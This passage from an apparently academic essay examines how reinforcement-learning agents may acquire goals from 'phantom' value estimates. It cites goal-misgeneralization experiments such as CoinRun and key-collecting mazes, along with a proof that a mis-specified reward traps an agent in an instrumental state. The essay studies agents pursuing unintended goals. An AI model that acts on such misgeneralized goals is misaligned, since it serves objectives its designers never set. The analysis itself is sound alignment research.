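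Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether an agent has a goal by comparing the probability of its path if it is pursuing some reward function with the probability if it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without any goal. This test does not depend on where a preference came from. In a small grid, one policy still went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent with a goal. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07.

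An agent that went to a square because of phantom value could take the same paths as one that received a reward there. If goals are identified by comparing behaviour with what possible reward functions would produce, the first agent would therefore have the goal of reaching that square. This test requires a list of possible reward functions and soon becomes impractical in large environments. It also can't separate goals that produce the same behaviour, such as moving right and moving to the wall in ordinary CoinRun levels.

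### Instrumental value without its origin

Suppose training in the three-state chain stops and the designer removes the reward. A greedy agent still walks to the exit, and it would walk the same way if no reward had ever been there and someone had typed the estimates into the table. In that extreme case, the estimates work like instrumental value, but there is nothing they are instrumental to. This suggests an argument that phantom value can give an agent a goal:

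1. The agent chooses its actions by its value estimates.
2. An estimate does not record where it came from.
3. Some estimates have no reward behind them.
4. The agent can therefore persistently seek a state that no reward ever favoured.

Q-learning agents, including DQN, are designed to choose the actions they estimate to be most valuable, except when exploring at random. In actor-critic methods, value estimates determine behaviour less directly, and in the CoinRun experiment the agent's behaviour did not follow them.

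Standard algorithms do not record where an estimate came from, but a designer who stores values in a table could track this with a second table. The second table would start with the same initial numbers and receive the same updates, using the first table's next action in each target but setting every reward to zero. It would then always contain the part of each estimate that came from the initial numbers. The separation is exact, but it would not flag the lucky slot machine, whose estimate came from a real payout. With a neural network, the two parts would not stay separate, because approximation errors feed into both.

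Some value estimates have no reward behind them, as in the two-state example with a shared weight. The loop that Chen and colleagues describe is a less clear case because it starts from a real reward and exaggerates it.

A wrong value estimate leads to persistent behaviour only if training has stopped or does not correct the estimate. If training has stopped, the value table is frozen and a greedy agent goes to the same place indefinitely. An agent that continues to learn can also persist. Suppose one door leads to reward-free rooms with ten actions each and another leads to reward-free rooms with two. With fresh errors of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the doors' estimates settle at about 7.4 and 3.0. The agent always takes the door to the ten-action rooms, even if a third door ends the episode with a real reward of 5. Its lasting preference for places with many equally good options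 comes entirely from taking the maximum over noisy estimates.

This example is arithmetic under convenient assumptions. That real agents acquire lasting goals this way is an inference. The closest experiments, the edge-of-reach study by Sims and colleagues and the BorderWorld experiment, both produced inflated estimates that training did not correct. It would be better evidence of a goal if an agent that had stopped learning found another way to the overvalued state when its usual route was blocked, but neither experiment tested this.

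There is better evidence that agents can pursue something useful only as a means to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where each chest takes one key to open and only opening chests gives a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed the reward and gained nothing. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys that the screen displayed as its inventory. The preference for keys traces back to a reward, so this is an intermediate case and does not establish the extreme one.

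*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves how much damage a related confusion can do when it occurs in the reward function. Its example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1 and a terminal state with a large reward $M$. The agent has to pass through the instrumental state to reach the terminal one, then returns to the common state for a long wait. It aims to maximize the average reward per step.

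Suppose $M$ is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that always moves on then earns 99 in about 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 5, a twentieth of $M$. Under this reward function, moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value has this effect if $M$ is large enough and visits to the terminal state are rare enough.

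An accurate critic does not cause this problem, even though it also gives the instrumental state a high value. Staying there brings a penalty of 1 per step and only postpones the reward, so the agent moves on. A high estimate makes an agent go to a state, but the agent does not receive the estimate as reward for being there.

Another of their theorems shows how an unsupported value could become a reward. A common method trains a reward function on people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. If people choose by the value they expect to follow, and each comparison covers a single step from the same state, the learned reward function equals the people's value function plus a constant. The theorem holds for any value function, so it should also hold for a mistaken one. A person who overrates a useless state would then pass the error on to an agent as reward. Even if the agent estimated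 the resulting returns perfectly, and so had no phantom value by the formula, it would still seek the useless state.

### Objections and replies

One objection to calling these values goals is that a value estimate is a prediction, so an inflated one is a false belief rather than a desire. Someone who walks to a bakery without knowing it is closed still wants bread. The objection holds for many agents that are still learning, because they lower the estimate when the reward fails to arrive. But Q-learning uses the same number as a prediction when it updates and as a preference when it chooses an action, and evidence does not always change that number. The objection is also weaker for a frozen actor, which stores no prediction that could be false. Whether such an actor has a goal depends on whether it reaches the same state from new starting points and around obstacles, or only repeats a habit.

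A second objection is that more learning would remove the error, as it does for a table of discounted values if the agent keeps trying every action and the step sizes are suitable. Varied experience also corrected the wrong goal in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level also went to coins placed elsewhere.

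However, the training has to include situations that expose the error, and more levels with the coin at the end would not have exposed it. In the reward-free world, even resetting every estimate to its correct value would help only temporarily, because the same updates would raise the estimates to 5.4 again. The objection holds for many errors, but not when the learning rule recreates the error or when learning has ended.

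Like any error, a phantom value has causes. An estimate can be high because of its initial value, the way a network extrapolates, or the use of a maximum. It is therefore more precise to say that a phantom value has no origin in reward than that it has no origin. None of these causes is evidence that anything worthwhile happens in the overvalued state. An arbitrary cause does not disqualify something as a goal, however, since a designer's choice of reward function can be just as arbitrary.

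The last objection, which limits the argument considerably, is that many current systems do not choose their actions with a critic. An actor trained with PPO runs without its critic, and results in CoinRun show that the two can have different preferences. Critic errors can still influence the actor during training, but no experiment has traced a lasting preference in such an actor to a value estimate that no reward supported.

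Some systems without a Q-learning critic do use estimates when they act. One answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* gives AlphaGo and best-of-$n$ sampling as examples. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, combined a learned value estimate with the results of simulated games played to the end. Those results do not depend on the estimate, so they can offset some of its errors. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes several responses and a learned reward model picks the one with the highest score. The winning score is likely to be too high, as in the optimizer's curse, but it is not used in later targets. The argument therefore applies most directly to agents that use bootstrapped estimates to choose their actions, and only indirectly to policies trained with a critic's help.
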